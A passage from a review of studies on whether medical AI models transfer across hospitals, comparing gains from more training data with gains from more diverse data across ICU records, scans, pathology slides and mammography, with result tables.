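| Death | Amsterdam | 0.839 | 0.746 | 0.776 | 0.787 |
| | Switzerland | 0.753 | 0.859 | 0.730 | 0.756 |
| | eICU | 0.825 | 0.800 | 0.856 | 0.848 |
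| | MIMIC | 0.816 | 0.808 | 0.821 | 0.869 |
| | Other three | 0.827 | 0.785 | 0.828 | 0.839 |
| Kidney injury | Amsterdam | 0.885 | 0.645 | 0.675 | 0.766 |
| | Switzerland | 0.704 | 0.826 | 0.640 | 0.641 |
| | eICU | 0.866 | 0.707 | 0.875 | 0.848 |
| | MIMIC | 0.884 | 0.709 | 0.842 | 0.876 |
| | Other three | 0.856 | 0.683 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
| Sepsis | Amsterdam | 0.753 | 0.672 | 0.598 | 0.673 |
| | Switzerland | 0.723 | 0.785 | 0.597 | 0.657 |
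| | eICU | 0.697 | 0.695 | 0.741 | 0.764 |
| | MIMIC | 0.700 | 0.722 | 0.697 | 0.816 |
| | Other three | 0.742 | 0.746 | 0.711 | 0.787 |

When models were tested on data from the same database they were trained on, their AUROCs ranged from 0.741 to 0.885. When they were tested on another database, AUROC fell in 34 of the 36 pairings. The Amsterdam kidney model's AUROC fell the most, from 0.885 to 0.675 on eICU and 0.645 on the Swiss data.

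Models trained on one outside database had a mean AUROC of 0.739 across the 12 combinations of outcome and test database. Pooling the three outside databases raised the mean to 0.787, while training on the test database's own patients gave 0.832. Pooling therefore closed about half of the gap between training on a single outside database and training on local patients.

The pooled models roughly matched the best single outside source, scoring 0.004 lower on average. That is useful because a developer can't know in advance which source will be best. But pooling did better than the best single source in all four sepsis tests and worse in all four kidney tests. On eICU, for example, the kidney model trained on MIMIC alone scored 0.842, and the pooled model scored 0.804. The researchers weighted each database equally in pooled training, whatever its size, so the Swiss records had as much influence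 as MIMIC's.

The Swiss kidney records seem to be unusual. The best outside model scored 0.709 there, against 0.826 for the local one. Low urine output is one sign of kidney injury, and the Swiss hospital recorded the rate of urine output directly, while the researchers had to calculate it for the other databases. The kidney injury label may therefore mean something slightly different in Switzerland, which would be concept shift.

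### What a local model would have scored

A model can perform as well at a new hospital as it did where it was trained and still be a poor choice for the new hospital. Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues give the example of a sepsis model with an AUROC of 0.749 on eICU, where they trained it, and 0.769 on MIMIC (their figures here differ slightly from those in the table). A model trained on MIMIC's own patients reached 0.824, which is 0.055 higher than the outside model.

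Sepsis was evidently easier to predict in MIMIC. One reason may be that the researchers labeled it differently in eICU. They normally counted an infection as suspected only if the patient had both antibiotics and a culture (a lab test for infection). eICU had no reliable culture records, so there they relied on antibiotics alone.

A drop in score on new data can also make a model seem to transfer worse than it does. The sepsis model trained on MIMIC scored 0.119 lower on eICU than on MIMIC, but a model trained on eICU itself scored only 0.044 higher than the MIMIC model there, so most of the drop came from eICU being harder for any model.

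How much local data a hospital needs before it should ignore outside data depends on how much its patients differ from those elsewhere. Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, studied this with nine ICU databases and 400,000 patients. They trained a model on outside data, then counted how many local patients a purely local model needed to match it. For five of their six main databases, the local model needed roughly 1,500 to 15,000 patients, depending on the database and the outcome. Beyond about 10,000 to 50,000 local patients, the outside data added nothing. Between those two points, refitting the outside model on local patients worked best. For a Chinese children's hospital, whose patients differed most from the rest, the local model needed only about 100 patients to match the outside model on some predictions.

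The four-database experiment fits this pattern. Amsterdam had only 764 stays with sepsis, and adding the other three databases to its own data raised its sepsis AUROC from 0.753 to 0.808. eICU had 5,835 such stays, and adding the other databases raised its AUROC only from 0.741 to 0.744.

In *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) compared models of differing complexity on MIMIC and on records from a hospital in Dresden. Simpler models kept more of their performance at the other hospital and needed less local data to do well. A small hospital may therefore do better to train a simple model on its own patients than to import a complex one.

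### Calibration at the new hospital

Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues adjusted each model's predicted risks to match outcomes in held-out data from its training sources. The models trained on pooled data still often overestimated risk at a source not used in training.

Differences in prevalence probably explain part of this. Kidney injury occurred in 18.6 percent of the Amsterdam stays, but in 37 percent of stays in the other three databases combined. A model calibrated on those three will therefore tend to overpredict kidney injury in Amsterdam, and adding more hospitals to the pool would not change Amsterdam's rate.

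### Algorithms built to improve transfer

Ordinary pooled training minimizes a model's errors on the combined data and pays no attention to whether a pattern holds at every source. Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues also tried five algorithms that do:

- CORAL penalizes a network if its internal representations have different averages or correlations in different databases.
- VREx penalizes a network if its errors are larger in some databases than in others.
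- Fishr looks at the changes to the network that each patient's record calls for during training, and penalizes differences between databases in how much those changes vary.
- MLDG repeatedly sets aside some of the training databases and favors changes that also reduce errors on them.
- GroupDRO gives more weight to the databases on which the network is doing worst.

None of the methods consistently beat ordinary pooled training across the 12 tests. VREx produced the largest gain, raising the AUROC for kidney injury in Switzerland from 0.683 to 0.754, but it lowered the AUROC for kidney injury on eICU from 0.804 to 0.656. GroupDRO was the safest, because it was significantly better than ordinary training in two tests and never significantly worse, but its average AUROC was almost the same (0.787 versus 0.786).

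The researchers suggest that three training databases may be too few for an algorithm to identify which patterns are stable. Some of the algorithms' assumptions also look doubtful here. For example, VREx pushes a network toward equal errors in every database, but even local models predict sepsis much better in MIMIC than in eICU.

Londschien and colleagues had more success using five or six training databases and a different penalty, called anchor regularization, which applies when a model's predictions for one database are too high or too low on average. For a database with n observations, the penalty in the linear version is (γ − 1) × n × (average error)², where γ sets its strength. With a well-chosen γ, the error in predicting creatinine a day ahead fell by about 1 percent for four of the nine databases and by about 3 percent for the children's hospital. These gains are larger than they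 sound, because for one older set of Boston records, a local model needed about twice as many patients to match the improved model as to match the ordinary one.

It is hard to choose γ without data from the new hospital. The usual method is to leave out each training database in turn and see which value works best on the one left out. This gave values that were reasonable for hospitals similar to those in the training data but too low for the most unusual ones, which had the most to gain.

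### Size or variety

In the four-database experiment, models trained on the two American databases generally transferred better than those trained on the European ones. eICU is both the largest database and the most varied, so the good results of models trained on it could come from its size or its variety.

MIMIC provides a partial check because it has less than half as many stays as eICU, all from one hospital. Models trained on MIMIC still did about as well in Europe as those trained on eICU. They did better in five of the six tests on the Amsterdam and Swiss databases, with an average AUROC of 0.773 against 0.765. eICU's additional patients and 207 additional hospitals apparently made no difference there. American hospitals may resemble each other in the ways that matter for a model moving to Europe, in which case data from 208 of them is less diverse than one would expect from that many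 hospitals.

Within the United States, the variety in eICU may be more useful. Johnson, Pollard and Naumann (2018), in *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients*, used 50,106 stays at 46 eICU hospitals. They trained a logistic regression on half of the hospitals to predict death and tested it on the other half. On the training hospitals, its AUROC was 0.854 in cross-validation (repeatedly training on part of the data and testing on the rest). At the other hospitals, the AUROC was only slightly lower overall but ranged from 0.688 to 0.933. Calibration varied a good deal, with actual deaths ranging from 0.56 to 1.43 times the number predicted.

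They then compared this model with a local one at the largest of the new hospitals. The local model's AUROC rose from 0.614 to 0.796 after 2,400 patients, but the transferred model scored 0.849. Two other hospitals showed a similar pattern.

Johnson and colleagues conclude that hospitals should share data. That seems right, but their experiment doesn't show whether the transferred model did better because its data came from many hospitals or because there was much more of it. The local model also had very few deaths to learn from, given its 82 inputs. *The Data Addition Dilemma* reports mortality of only 1.9 percent at this hospital in a similar sample, which would mean about 46 deaths among 2,400 patients. A fairer comparison would have included a third model, trained on 2,400 patients drawn from all the training hospitals.

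*Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (Pike, 2026) came closer to this comparison. Pike trained models to predict death using data from 7,762 patients at the Boston hospital that supplies MIMIC's records, then tested them on later patients there and on 43,878 eICU patients from 204 hospitals. The models used different kinds of information, which transferred differently.

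Changes in a patient's condition over time transferred well. Adding them to the latest measurements raised the AUROC on eICU from 0.790 to 0.819, so one hospital's data was enough to make them useful elsewhere. The timing and frequency of measurements, which depend on each hospital's routines, did not transfer. When they were added too, the AUROC rose from 0.870 to 0.876 on later Boston patients but stayed at about 0.82 on eICU.

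Pike then nearly quadrupled the training data by adding the later Boston patients, but measurement patterns still gave no clear benefit on eICU. When Pike instead trained the models on 7,762 eICU patients, measurement patterns did improve predictions in Boston. So the models learned something transferable about measurement from a small sample across many hospitals, but not from a much larger sample from one hospital.

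This is the best evidence from intensive care that diversity can matter more than scale, but it is limited. The improvements were small, and Pike planned this part of the analysis only after seeing the main results. Pike also acknowledges that the two databases differ in their patients and definitions. The model trained on eICU had an easier test, because it had to work at only one new hospital, while the Boston model had to work at 204.

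### Choosing which hospitals to add

In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen considered a hospital that has used all its own data and could add records from other hospitals. They wanted to improve predictions at that hospital, not at a new one. They trained models to predict death using data from 12 large eICU hospitals, with 1,500 training stays from each.

The effect of adding a hospital's records depended on both the source hospital and the target hospital. Adding records from hospital 443 raised the AUROC at hospital 243 by 0.08 but lowered it at hospital 420 by 0.01. Sources whose data worked well alone at the target hospital also tended to be good ones to add.

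Shen, Raji and Chen explain this as a trade-off. More data reduces errors due to chance, but data from elsewhere makes the training set less like the hospital's own patients. In their simplest example, the training set's distance from the target is a weighted average of its sources' distances. If a hospital adds 4,500 outside stays to 1,500 of its own, the outside sources carry three quarters of the weight. Whether the addition helps depends on how much their patients differ from the hospital's own.

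To measure the distance between two hospitals' records, the researchers train a simple classifier to tell them apart. Its average score for the outside records is about 0.5 if it can't distinguish them and close to 1 if it easily can. Their rule is to add records from the hospitals with the lowest scores to the training data. The measure works just as well without outcomes, so a hospital needs only unlabeled records to use it. Differences in the patients' age, sex and race did not significantly predict how well a model would transfer.

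They tested the rule at hospital 199, where a logistic regression trained on local data had an AUROC of 0.842. Adding data from the three closest hospitals raised it to 0.855, but adding data from the three furthest made the model worse, lowering it to 0.826. Adding the same amount of data drawn from all the available hospitals left it at 0.842. Data from the furthest hospitals did not harm every type of model. A neural network at hospital 443 improved slightly even with data from the three furthest.

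The rule is only a rough guide. The correlation between the distance and the change in AUROC was −0.30, so distance accounted for about 9 percent of the variation between pairs of hospitals. The differences at hospital 199 are also small for a test set of 400 stays, which would include perhaps 20 to 40 deaths.

Choosing the most similar hospitals and choosing diverse ones suit different situations. A hospital that knows where it will use a model can look for similar sources, but a developer who doesn't know which hospitals will use the model has to rely on variety. Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues argue that each additional hospital in the training data improves the chance that at least one of them resembles the next user. By this reasoning, adding a 209th hospital much like the first 208 would help little.

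### Two health systems in one city

Similar hospitals can be far apart. Zamanzadeh, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Data-driven prediction of continuous renal replacement therapy survival*, studied a slow form of dialysis for patients too ill for the ordinary kind. About half of the adults who receive it die. The researchers trained a model on records from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) to predict which patients would recover or stabilize enough to move to ordinary dialysis.

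The model had an AUROC of 0.835 on other UCLA patients but only 0.633 at Cedars-Sinai, another Los Angeles health system. This drop of 0.202 is about as large as the Amsterdam kidney model's drop on eICU. A model trained at Cedars-Sinai also did worse at UCLA. Prevalence can't explain the loss, since about 52 percent of test patients at both health systems had a good outcome.

Missing inputs probably explain much of it. The UCLA model had 2,302 candidate inputs, but only about 630 were available in both systems' records. When one was missing at Cedars-Sinai, the researchers filled in a typical UCLA value for every patient, so that input could not help predict who would survive. Zamanzadeh and colleagues also note that UCLA had more lab tests available. Training on more UCLA patients would not have supplied the missing tests, and might have made the model rely on them more heavily.

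The researchers also trained a model on patients from both systems, using only inputs the two systems shared. It worked about equally well at both, scoring 0.770 at UCLA and 0.796 at Cedars-Sinai, but UCLA's own model did better at UCLA. The combined model's overall AUROC of 0.848 is higher than either figure because the test also included UCLA patients who never received this dialysis. The researchers had labeled all of them as patients who should not receive it, and the model could easily identify many of them.

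Before using the UCLA model, a hospital could have found the missing inputs by comparing the two systems' records, for example with the distance measure that Song and colleagues proposed for kidney models.

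## Medical images when amount and source are varied separately

Moving a health-record model to another health system often changes its list of inputs as well as its patients, as happened between UCLA and Cedars-Sinai. Scans mostly avoid this problem because a CT scan has much the same form at every hospital. Researchers can therefore keep the number of training examples fixed and change only their source. The pneumonia study that combined chest X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai changed both the number and the source, because the combined set was larger.

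### Equal numbers of scans from one hospital and from fifteen

The most direct test used a system that finds lesions on liver CT scans and sorts them into seven types, three malignant and four benign. Ying, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe it in *A multicenter clinical AI system study for detection and diagnosis*. They developed it with data from 18 Chinese hospitals, 15 for training and three for external validation. In one experiment, they trained two versions on 3,167 cases each, one using only cases from Sir Run Run Shaw Hospital in Hangzhou and the other using cases drawn at random from all 15 training hospitals. The table gives each version's accuracy on the seven types, with 95 percent confidence intervals. The last column shows the full system, trained on all 6,901 training patients.

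| Test hospital | 3,167 cases from one hospital | 3,167 cases from fifteen | All 6,901 patients from fifteen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhangzhou | 0.846 (0.821–0.871) | 0.891 (0.870–0.912) | 0.872 (0.848–0.895) |
| Quzhou | 0.810 (0.782–0.838) | 0.826 (0.797–0.854) | 0.856 (0.831–0.881) |
| Ningbo | 0.801 (0.769–0.833) | 0.813 (0.779–0.844) | 0.828 (0.798–0.859) |

The two smaller training sets are the same size, so any difference in scores comes from the data's source or from chance. Drawing the cases from 15 hospitals raised accuracy by 4.5 percentage points in Zhangzhou, 1.6 in Quzhou and 1.2 in Ningbo. The last two gains are well within the confidence intervals. Ying and colleagues do report statistically significant gains in sensitivity and specificity, but they describe only one training sample of each kind, and another might have given somewhat different scores.

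The two training sets also differed less than a comparison of one hospital with 15 suggests. Sir Run Run Shaw, the source of the single-hospital sample, was also one of the 15 hospitals and must have supplied at least 3,167 of the training cases. If each case is one patient, that is at least 46 percent of the total, so about half of the mixed sample probably came from there too. A more even mix of hospitals might have helped more.

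The full system was trained on more than twice as many cases from the same 15 hospitals. Accuracy rose by 3.0 points in Quzhou and 1.5 in Ningbo but fell by 1.9 in Zhangzhou. The average gain was 0.9 points, compared with 2.4 from changing the source. The intervals are wide, so this is only a hint that source mattered more. The experiment also did not include a much larger training set from Sir Run Run Shaw alone, which is the version the hospital group would most like to see.

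There wasn't much room for improvement anyway, because these hospitals seem to differ little in ways that matter for the task. The full system's accuracy was 0.880 on new patients from the training hospitals, not far above its external scores. Its lowest score, 0.805, came from later patients at Sir Run Run Shaw. Their lesions averaged 29 cubic centimeters, compared with 108 in the training data, and small lesions are often harder to classify. The different mix of cases at a hospital already used for training apparently lowered accuracy more than testing at new hospitals did.

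All 18 hospitals are in China. The largest gain from mixed data was at the Zhangzhou hospital, the only one of the three test hospitals outside Sir Run Run Shaw's province. Diversity may matter more when hospitals are farther apart, but three hospitals are too few to establish that.

### Learning curves for outlining lesions

Kutlusan and Li (2026), in *Medical Image Segmentation*, varied the amount of training data and tested every model on images from its training source and from other sources. The models were trained to outline lesions rather than name them, using polyps in colonoscopy images, tumors in breast ultrasound and lesions in close-up photographs of skin.

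They trained U-Nets, the standard type of network for this task, from scratch on the medical images alone. For comparison, they fine-tuned the smallest version of DINOv2 on the same images. DINOv2 had been pretrained on 142 million varied photographs with no medical focus and no labels. They measured the overlap between the model's outline and the correct one with the Dice score, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two outlines' areas. A perfect outline scores 1.

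With all the training data, the plain U-Net and the pretrained model did about equally well on new images from the training source. For polyps, the average overlap was 0.880 for the plain U-Net and 0.878 for the pretrained model. On external images, the pretrained model had higher overlap on all eight test sets, by 0.008 to 0.107 depending on the test set and the type of U-Net.

The eight results are not fully independent. All 60 images in one polyp set also appear in another, and two of the three skin sets come from the same archive as the training data. Kutlusan and Li found that repeating the same run could change the overlap score by up to 0.013, which is more than the pretrained model's lead over the plain U-Net on two of the skin sets.

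They then retrained the models on smaller portions of the data. The table shows the score of a U-Net variant minus that of the pretrained model, so a negative number means the U-Net did worse. The boundary score is the share of the two outlines that lies within about two pixels of the other.

| Task | Training images | Overlap, own source | Overlap, external | Boundary, external |
|---|---|---|---|---|
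| Polyps | 130 | −0.101 | −0.191 | −0.175 |
| | 326 | −0.050 | −0.135 | −0.126 |
| | 652 | −0.042 | −0.132 | −0.096 |
| | 1,305 | −0.006 | −0.066 | −0.011 |
| Breast tumors | 119 | −0.004 | −0.104 | −0.007 |
| | 239 | +0.003 | −0.070 | −0.003 |
| | 479 | +0.021 | −0.087 | +0.016 |
| Skin lesions | 518 | not tested | −0.013 | −0.009 |
| | 1,037 | not tested | +0.001 | +0.032 |
| | 2,075 | not tested | −0.005 | +0.021 |

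Kutlusan and Li conclude that more data closes the U-Net's gap with the pretrained model on the training source but not elsewhere. The breast results fit this well. With 119 images, the U-Net already matched the pretrained model on its own source, but with four times as much data it was still far behind on images from other institutions.

The conclusion is a little too strong for polyps. Ten times as much data cut the external overlap gap by about two thirds and nearly eliminated the external boundary gap. The boundary result partly reflects a weakness of the pretrained model, which divides each image into a 16-by-16 grid and therefore produces coarse outlines. The U-Net works at full resolution, so its outlines can keep getting more precise with more training examples. Skin lesions showed hardly any external gap, even with the smallest training set.

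Some of the underlying polyp scores are available, which helps because a gap between two models doesn't show how much either one improved. In a separate set of runs with 326 training images, the best U-Net scored 0.803 on its own sources and 0.641 on external images. With all 1,305 images, the scores were 0.872 and 0.712. Four times as much data raised both scores by about 0.07, so more data from the original sources also helped on external images. But the pretrained model, fine-tuned on only 326 training images, scored 0.744 on external images, higher than the U-Net trained on all 1,305.

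Other changes to training helped about as much as extra images. With 326 polyp images, stronger augmentation (training on randomly altered versions of the images) raised the U-Net's external score from 0.585 to 0.641. On the largest external polyp set, the plain U-Net scored 0.738, while an earlier published U-Net tested in the same way scored 0.512. Kutlusan and Li attribute almost all that difference to better training methods.

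The study doesn't isolate the effect of diversity, because DINOv2's pretraining added an enormous number of images as well as variety, and its architecture differs from a U-Net's. The study does show that the extra data need not come from hospitals. A hospital group with few outside scans could start from a model pretrained on ordinary photographs, although it would need to watch for missed lesions. The pretrained model found no lesion in 13 polyp images, most of which had small polyps, while the plain U-Net always found something.

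### More images in pretraining

Pretraining on medical images allows much larger experiments, because it doesn't require a doctor to label each image. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *BioVFM-21M*, collected 21 million images of ten types, including CT, MRI, X-ray and ultrasound, from more than 43 public sources. They pretrained the same model on three sets:

- 400,000 ultrasound images
- 200,000 images sampled from all ten types
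- the full 21 million images

The models were then tested on 12 diagnostic tasks. Replacing the ultrasound images with half as many images drawn from all ten types raised the average AUROC by 0.97 percent. Increasing the mixed set from 200,000 images to 21 million added only another 0.2 percent. The mixed set gave better results even on the ultrasound task, with an AUROC of 0.928 against 0.919 for the ultrasound images.

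This is weaker support for diversity than it seems, because the comparison favors the mixed set. Most of the 12 tasks don't involve ultrasound, so a model that has seen only ultrasound starts at a disadvantage. The variety is also in the type of image, so a collection with ten types of image from one hospital could show the same benefit. The average AUROC was already around 0.94, which leaves less room for further gain.

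This is also not external validation in the strict sense, because Liu and colleagues trained a simple classifier for each task on labeled images from that task's own dataset, using the pretrained model's representations as inputs. The results show how useful those representations are to someone who has local labels, but not how a finished diagnostic model would do at a hospital that supplied no labels.

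The largest study of chest X-rays has the same limitation. *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models* (Ilse, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) used X-rays from a single institution, the Mayo Clinic. The images came from scanners by 19 manufacturers, but 87 percent of the patients were white. The researchers continued the pretraining of two public models on sets of 30,000 to 3.5 million of these images. MedImageInsight learns by matching images to radiologists' reports, while RAD-DINO learns from the images alone.

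On other Mayo images, both models improved steadily. The researchers scored them by average precision, which is roughly the share of flagged images that really show the finding, averaged over all cutoffs. The scores followed a power law:

score = α × (number of images)^k

Here α is a constant, and k was 0.012 for MedImageInsight and 0.004 for RAD-DINO. Ten times as many images therefore multiplied the score by about 1.028 (10^0.012) for MedImageInsight and about 1.009 (10^0.004) for RAD-DINO.

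The outside test set was VinDr, a public collection of X-rays from Vietnam. The table gives average precision, out of 100, before the additional pretraining and after pretraining on all 3.5 million Mayo images.

| Model | Mayo, before | Mayo, after | VinDr, before | VinDr, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedImageInsight | 50.3 | 52.8 | 52.0 | 58.9 |
| RAD-DINO | 49.6 | 50.4 | 60.2 | 57.7 |

MedImageInsight improved on the Vietnamese images, but it needed more than 100,000 Mayo images to beat its original version there, compared with 30,000 to beat it on Mayo's own images. RAD-DINO got worse on the Vietnamese images. Ilse and colleagues see signs of catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a model learned earlier. They think the original RAD-DINO's training data, about 840,000 X-rays, may have resembled the Vietnamese images more closely than the Mayo data did.

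The best result on VinDr after training on the Mayo data was 60.7, from a version of MedImageInsight that also learned from labels for medical tubes. The original RAD-DINO scored 60.2 without training on any Mayo images. Training on millions of X-rays from one institution therefore gave almost no improvement over the better of the two public models on the Vietnamese images. VinDr has only about 9,000 images, a tenth of them for testing, so small differences in score are unreliable.

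Mayo data was much more useful for tracing tubes and catheters in another public dataset. RAD-DINO's error, measured as the distance between the traced tube and the real one, fell from 21.4 to 13.1 for breathing tubes and from 38.9 to 24.8 for feeding tubes. A breathing tube probably looks much the same in any hospital, whereas radiologists may differ over what counts as, say, a lung opacity. If so, tube tracing is closer to pure covariate shift, where more data from one source has the best chance of being enough.

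Ilse and colleagues did not pretrain a model on 3.5 million images from many institutions, so their curves can't show how much better a diverse collection of that size would do. Their results support their recommendation that institutions continue pretraining on their own images.

### Pathology models that group slides by hospital

Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of tissue that a laboratory has stained, mounted on glass slides and often scanned. Each step affects how the tissue looks. In one set of example images in *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026), tissue from a hospital in Utrecht is noticeably more purple than the same kind of tissue from Radboud University's hospital in Nijmegen.

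de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested whether pretrained models organize images by disease or by such traces. A model represents each image as a list of numbers, so it is possible to find the 50 images whose representations are closest to a given one. The researchers counted how many of these neighbors showed the same type of cancer and how many came from the same medical center. They added up both counts over all the images and divided the first by the second to get a robustness index:

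robustness index = neighbors with the same cancer type / neighbors from the same center

If an average image had 30 neighbors with the same cancer and 40 from the same center, the index would be 0.75. A higher index means the type of cancer matters more relative to the center.

The test used 2,000 image patches covering five types of cancer from five centers. Of ten public models, only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, lower than the 0.84 scored by the version it replaced. A simple classifier using Phikon-v2's representations identified the center 99 percent of the time but the cancer type only 83 percent of the time.

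The grouping also affected diagnosis. de Jong and colleagues classified each patch by the labels of its nearest neighbors and checked which neighbors caused the errors. If the center had no influence, a fifth of the misleading neighbors would have come from the same center as the patch. For Phikon-v2, more than 95 percent of the closest misleading neighbors did. This analysis connects the hospital signal to wrong answers, unlike the chest X-ray studies that only showed that a model's representations contain information about which hospital an image came from.

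Later studies use a benchmark called PathoROB, which covers 28 biological classes and 34 medical centers, according to *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026). The benchmark's version of the index runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when an image's neighbors share its tissue class but come from other centers. *Multimodal LLMs Outperform Pathology Foundation Models in Cross-Domain Histological Similarity* uses the cross-institution matching test described earlier, in which guessing is right half the time.

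The table shows both measures alongside the number of pretraining slides. The PathoROB scores come from *HERO* (Li, Amidi and colleagues, 2026), which introduces the HERO model. The matching scores are averages over three collections of slides.

| Model | Slides in pretraining | PathoROB index | Correct matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midnight | 12,000 | | 49% |
| Phikon-v2 | 60,000 | 0.469 | |
| UNI | 100,000 | 0.598 | |
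| Prov-GigaPath | 171,000 | 0.630 | |
| UNI2 | 350,000 | 0.757 | 49% |
| H-optimus-0 | 500,000 | | 34% |
| HERO | 575,000 | 0.892 | |
| H-Optimus-1 | 1,000,000 | 0.814 | |
| Virchow2 | 3,100,000 | 0.861 | 54% |

*Multimodal LLMs Outperform Pathology Foundation Models in Cross-Domain Histological Similarity* concludes that more training data doesn't solve the problem. Midnight did as well as UNI2 with about a thirtieth as many slides, and much better than H-optimus-0. Another model, CONCH v1.5, learned from image-caption pairs and got 47 percent. But the study is weak evidence against scale, because it compared only five pathology models and the one with the most slides did best.

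Apart from HERO, the more slides a model was trained on, the higher its PathoROB index. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites Kömen and colleagues' evaluation of 20 models, which found a correlation of 0.69 between the amount of training data and robustness. None of the 20 was fully robust, and performance still dropped between centers after correcting the colors, adjusting the representations, or doing both.

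### What differs between published models

None of these comparisons changes only the number of slides. Developers with larger archives often have slides from more laboratories too, so an apparent benefit of scale could come from diversity. They may also train larger networks with newer methods. Some models also have an advantage on particular tests. For example, Midnight was trained on slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public American collection that also supplied slides for the matching test. A clean test would be to train the same model design twice on equal numbers of slides, once from one laboratory and once from many, as Ying and colleagues did with liver scans.

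HERO is an exception because it has the highest index even though it used less than a fifth as many slides as Virchow2 and its slides all came from one laboratory. Its developers work at Caris Life Sciences, which analyzes tumor samples. Such companies receive samples from many hospitals, so HERO's slides may be more varied than "one laboratory" suggests.

Li and colleagues also sorted 1.1 billion small image tiles into 10,000 groups by appearance and limited how many each group could contribute, leaving 500 million. This kept common tissue from crowding out rare tissue. During training, they randomly varied the strength of each stain to imitate differences between laboratories. They acknowledge that their comparison can't separate the effects of the archive, the selection, the architecture and the training method. They tested their own model but took the other models' PathoROB scores from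 published results.

Changing one model at a time gives better evidence that training methods matter. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports further training of several existing models to make them less sensitive to stains and scanners. The PathoROB index rose by 0.048 to 0.366 for every model, and the scores converged on about 0.9. Each model's original pretraining did not change, so a larger or more diverse archive cannot explain the gains. The models became slightly worse at telling tissue classes apart on one of the benchmark's collections.

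## Breast and eye screening models in other countries

The best evidence that a model trained on data from one place can work elsewhere comes from Mirai, which was trained to predict breast cancer using data from a single American hospital and then worked about equally well in Sweden, Taiwan, Israel and Brazil. Google's model for diabetic eye disease was trained on more varied data, but it also did well in a country that had supplied none of it.

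### Mirai at seven hospitals

Yala, Mikhael and colleagues (2021), in *Toward robust mammography-based models for breast cancer risk*, trained Mirai on 210,819 mammography exams of 56,786 women at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston. The model estimates a woman's risk of being diagnosed with breast cancer over the next one to five years. An exam has four X-ray images, two of each breast. One network converts each image into a list of numbers, and a second combines the four lists. Mirai can also use risk factors such as age and family history, but it doesn't depend on a new hospital having recorded them, because it can estimate them from the images.

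The dataset was large but narrow. White women accounted for 81 percent of the exams, and nearly all the images came from two models of Hologic machine.

Researchers who test Mirai usually report a C-index, which extends the AUROC to outcomes that occur at different times. It is roughly the probability that, of two women, the one diagnosed sooner had the higher predicted risk. Yala later led a larger validation at seven hospitals in five countries. The ASCO Post's *AI-Based Breast Cancer Risk Model* gives these results:

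| Hospital | Exams | Exams followed by cancer within five years | C-index (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts General, US | 25,855 | 588 | 0.75 (0.72–0.78) |
| Novant, US | 14,157 | 235 | 0.75 (0.70–0.80) |
| Emory, US | 44,008 | 1,003 | 0.77 (0.75–0.79) |
| Maccabi-Assuta, Israel | 6,189 | 186 | 0.77 (0.73–0.81) |
| Karolinska, Sweden | 19,328 | 1,413 | 0.81 (0.79–0.82) |
| Chang Gung, Taiwan | 13,356 | 244 | 0.79 (0.76–0.83) |
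| Barretos, Brazil | 5,900 | 146 | 0.84 (0.81–0.88) |

Mirai did at least as well at each of the six outside hospitals as on new patients in Boston. At Emory, it caught 33.9 percent of cancers in Black women and 40.0 percent in white women, with specificities of 90.7 and 91.9 percent. The ASCO Post calls these results similar, though Mirai missed a larger share of the Black women's cancers. The Boston test set had too few Black women to show whether Mirai works as well for them as for white women. Its C-index for Black women was 0.71, with a confidence interval from 0.55 to 0.90.

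The differences between hospitals are hard to interpret because the C-index depends on how many of the cancers were already visible. In Boston, Mirai's AUROC was 0.84 for cancers diagnosed within a year but 0.76 over five years. *Validation of the Mirai model for predicting breast cancer risk* (Avendano, Marino and colleagues, 2024) reports that the C-indices in the seven-hospital study ranged from 0.69 to 0.78 once recent diagnoses were excluded. Part of Mirai's success therefore comes from detecting cancers that already exist, both in Boston and abroad.

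### Hiding the machine from the model

Mammograms carry traces of the machine that took them, and Yala and colleagues tried to keep these traces out of Mirai's predictions through adversarial training. In this method, a second network is trained to identify the machine from Mirai's internal representations, while Mirai is trained to make that network fail and still predict cancer accurately. A classifier given only Mirai's risk scores could identify the machine with an AUROC of 0.76 without adversarial training, but only 0.50, or chance, with it.

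Knowing which machine was used would hardly have helped to predict cancer in this dataset, because cancer followed 2.5 percent of the training exams on one model of machine and 2.4 percent on the other. The danger was that the same woman could get a different score on a different machine, which matters most when a hospital uses a fixed threshold.

Yala and colleagues also tested an older, image-only model, equivalent to Mirai's image network trained on its own, that used the same Boston training data. They set each model's threshold in Boston, where both had a specificity of about 85 percent, and used the same thresholds abroad. The table shows the share of future cancers that each model flagged, excluding those diagnosed within six months.

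| Hospital | Image-only model | Mirai |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts General | 32.9% | 39.7% |
| Karolinska | 0.6% | 26.0% |
| Chang Gung | 2.2% | 37.4% |

The image-only model could still rank women abroad by cancer risk. Its five-year AUROC was 0.73 in Boston, 0.71 at Karolinska and 0.70 at Chang Gung, and with new thresholds it caught 18.9 and 24.5 percent of the cancers at the two foreign hospitals. But a clinic abroad using the Boston threshold would have missed almost every case.

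Both models were trained on data from the same hospital, so the difference must come from Mirai's design rather than the amount or diversity of data. Adversarial training is only one possible cause, since Mirai also combines the four images and learns from several time points at once. Yala and colleagues tested Mirai without adversarial training, but only on Boston data. They also acknowledge that they didn't test Mirai on unfamiliar machines. All the Karolinska images came from Hologic machines, as the training images did.

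### Weaker results on other machines and patients

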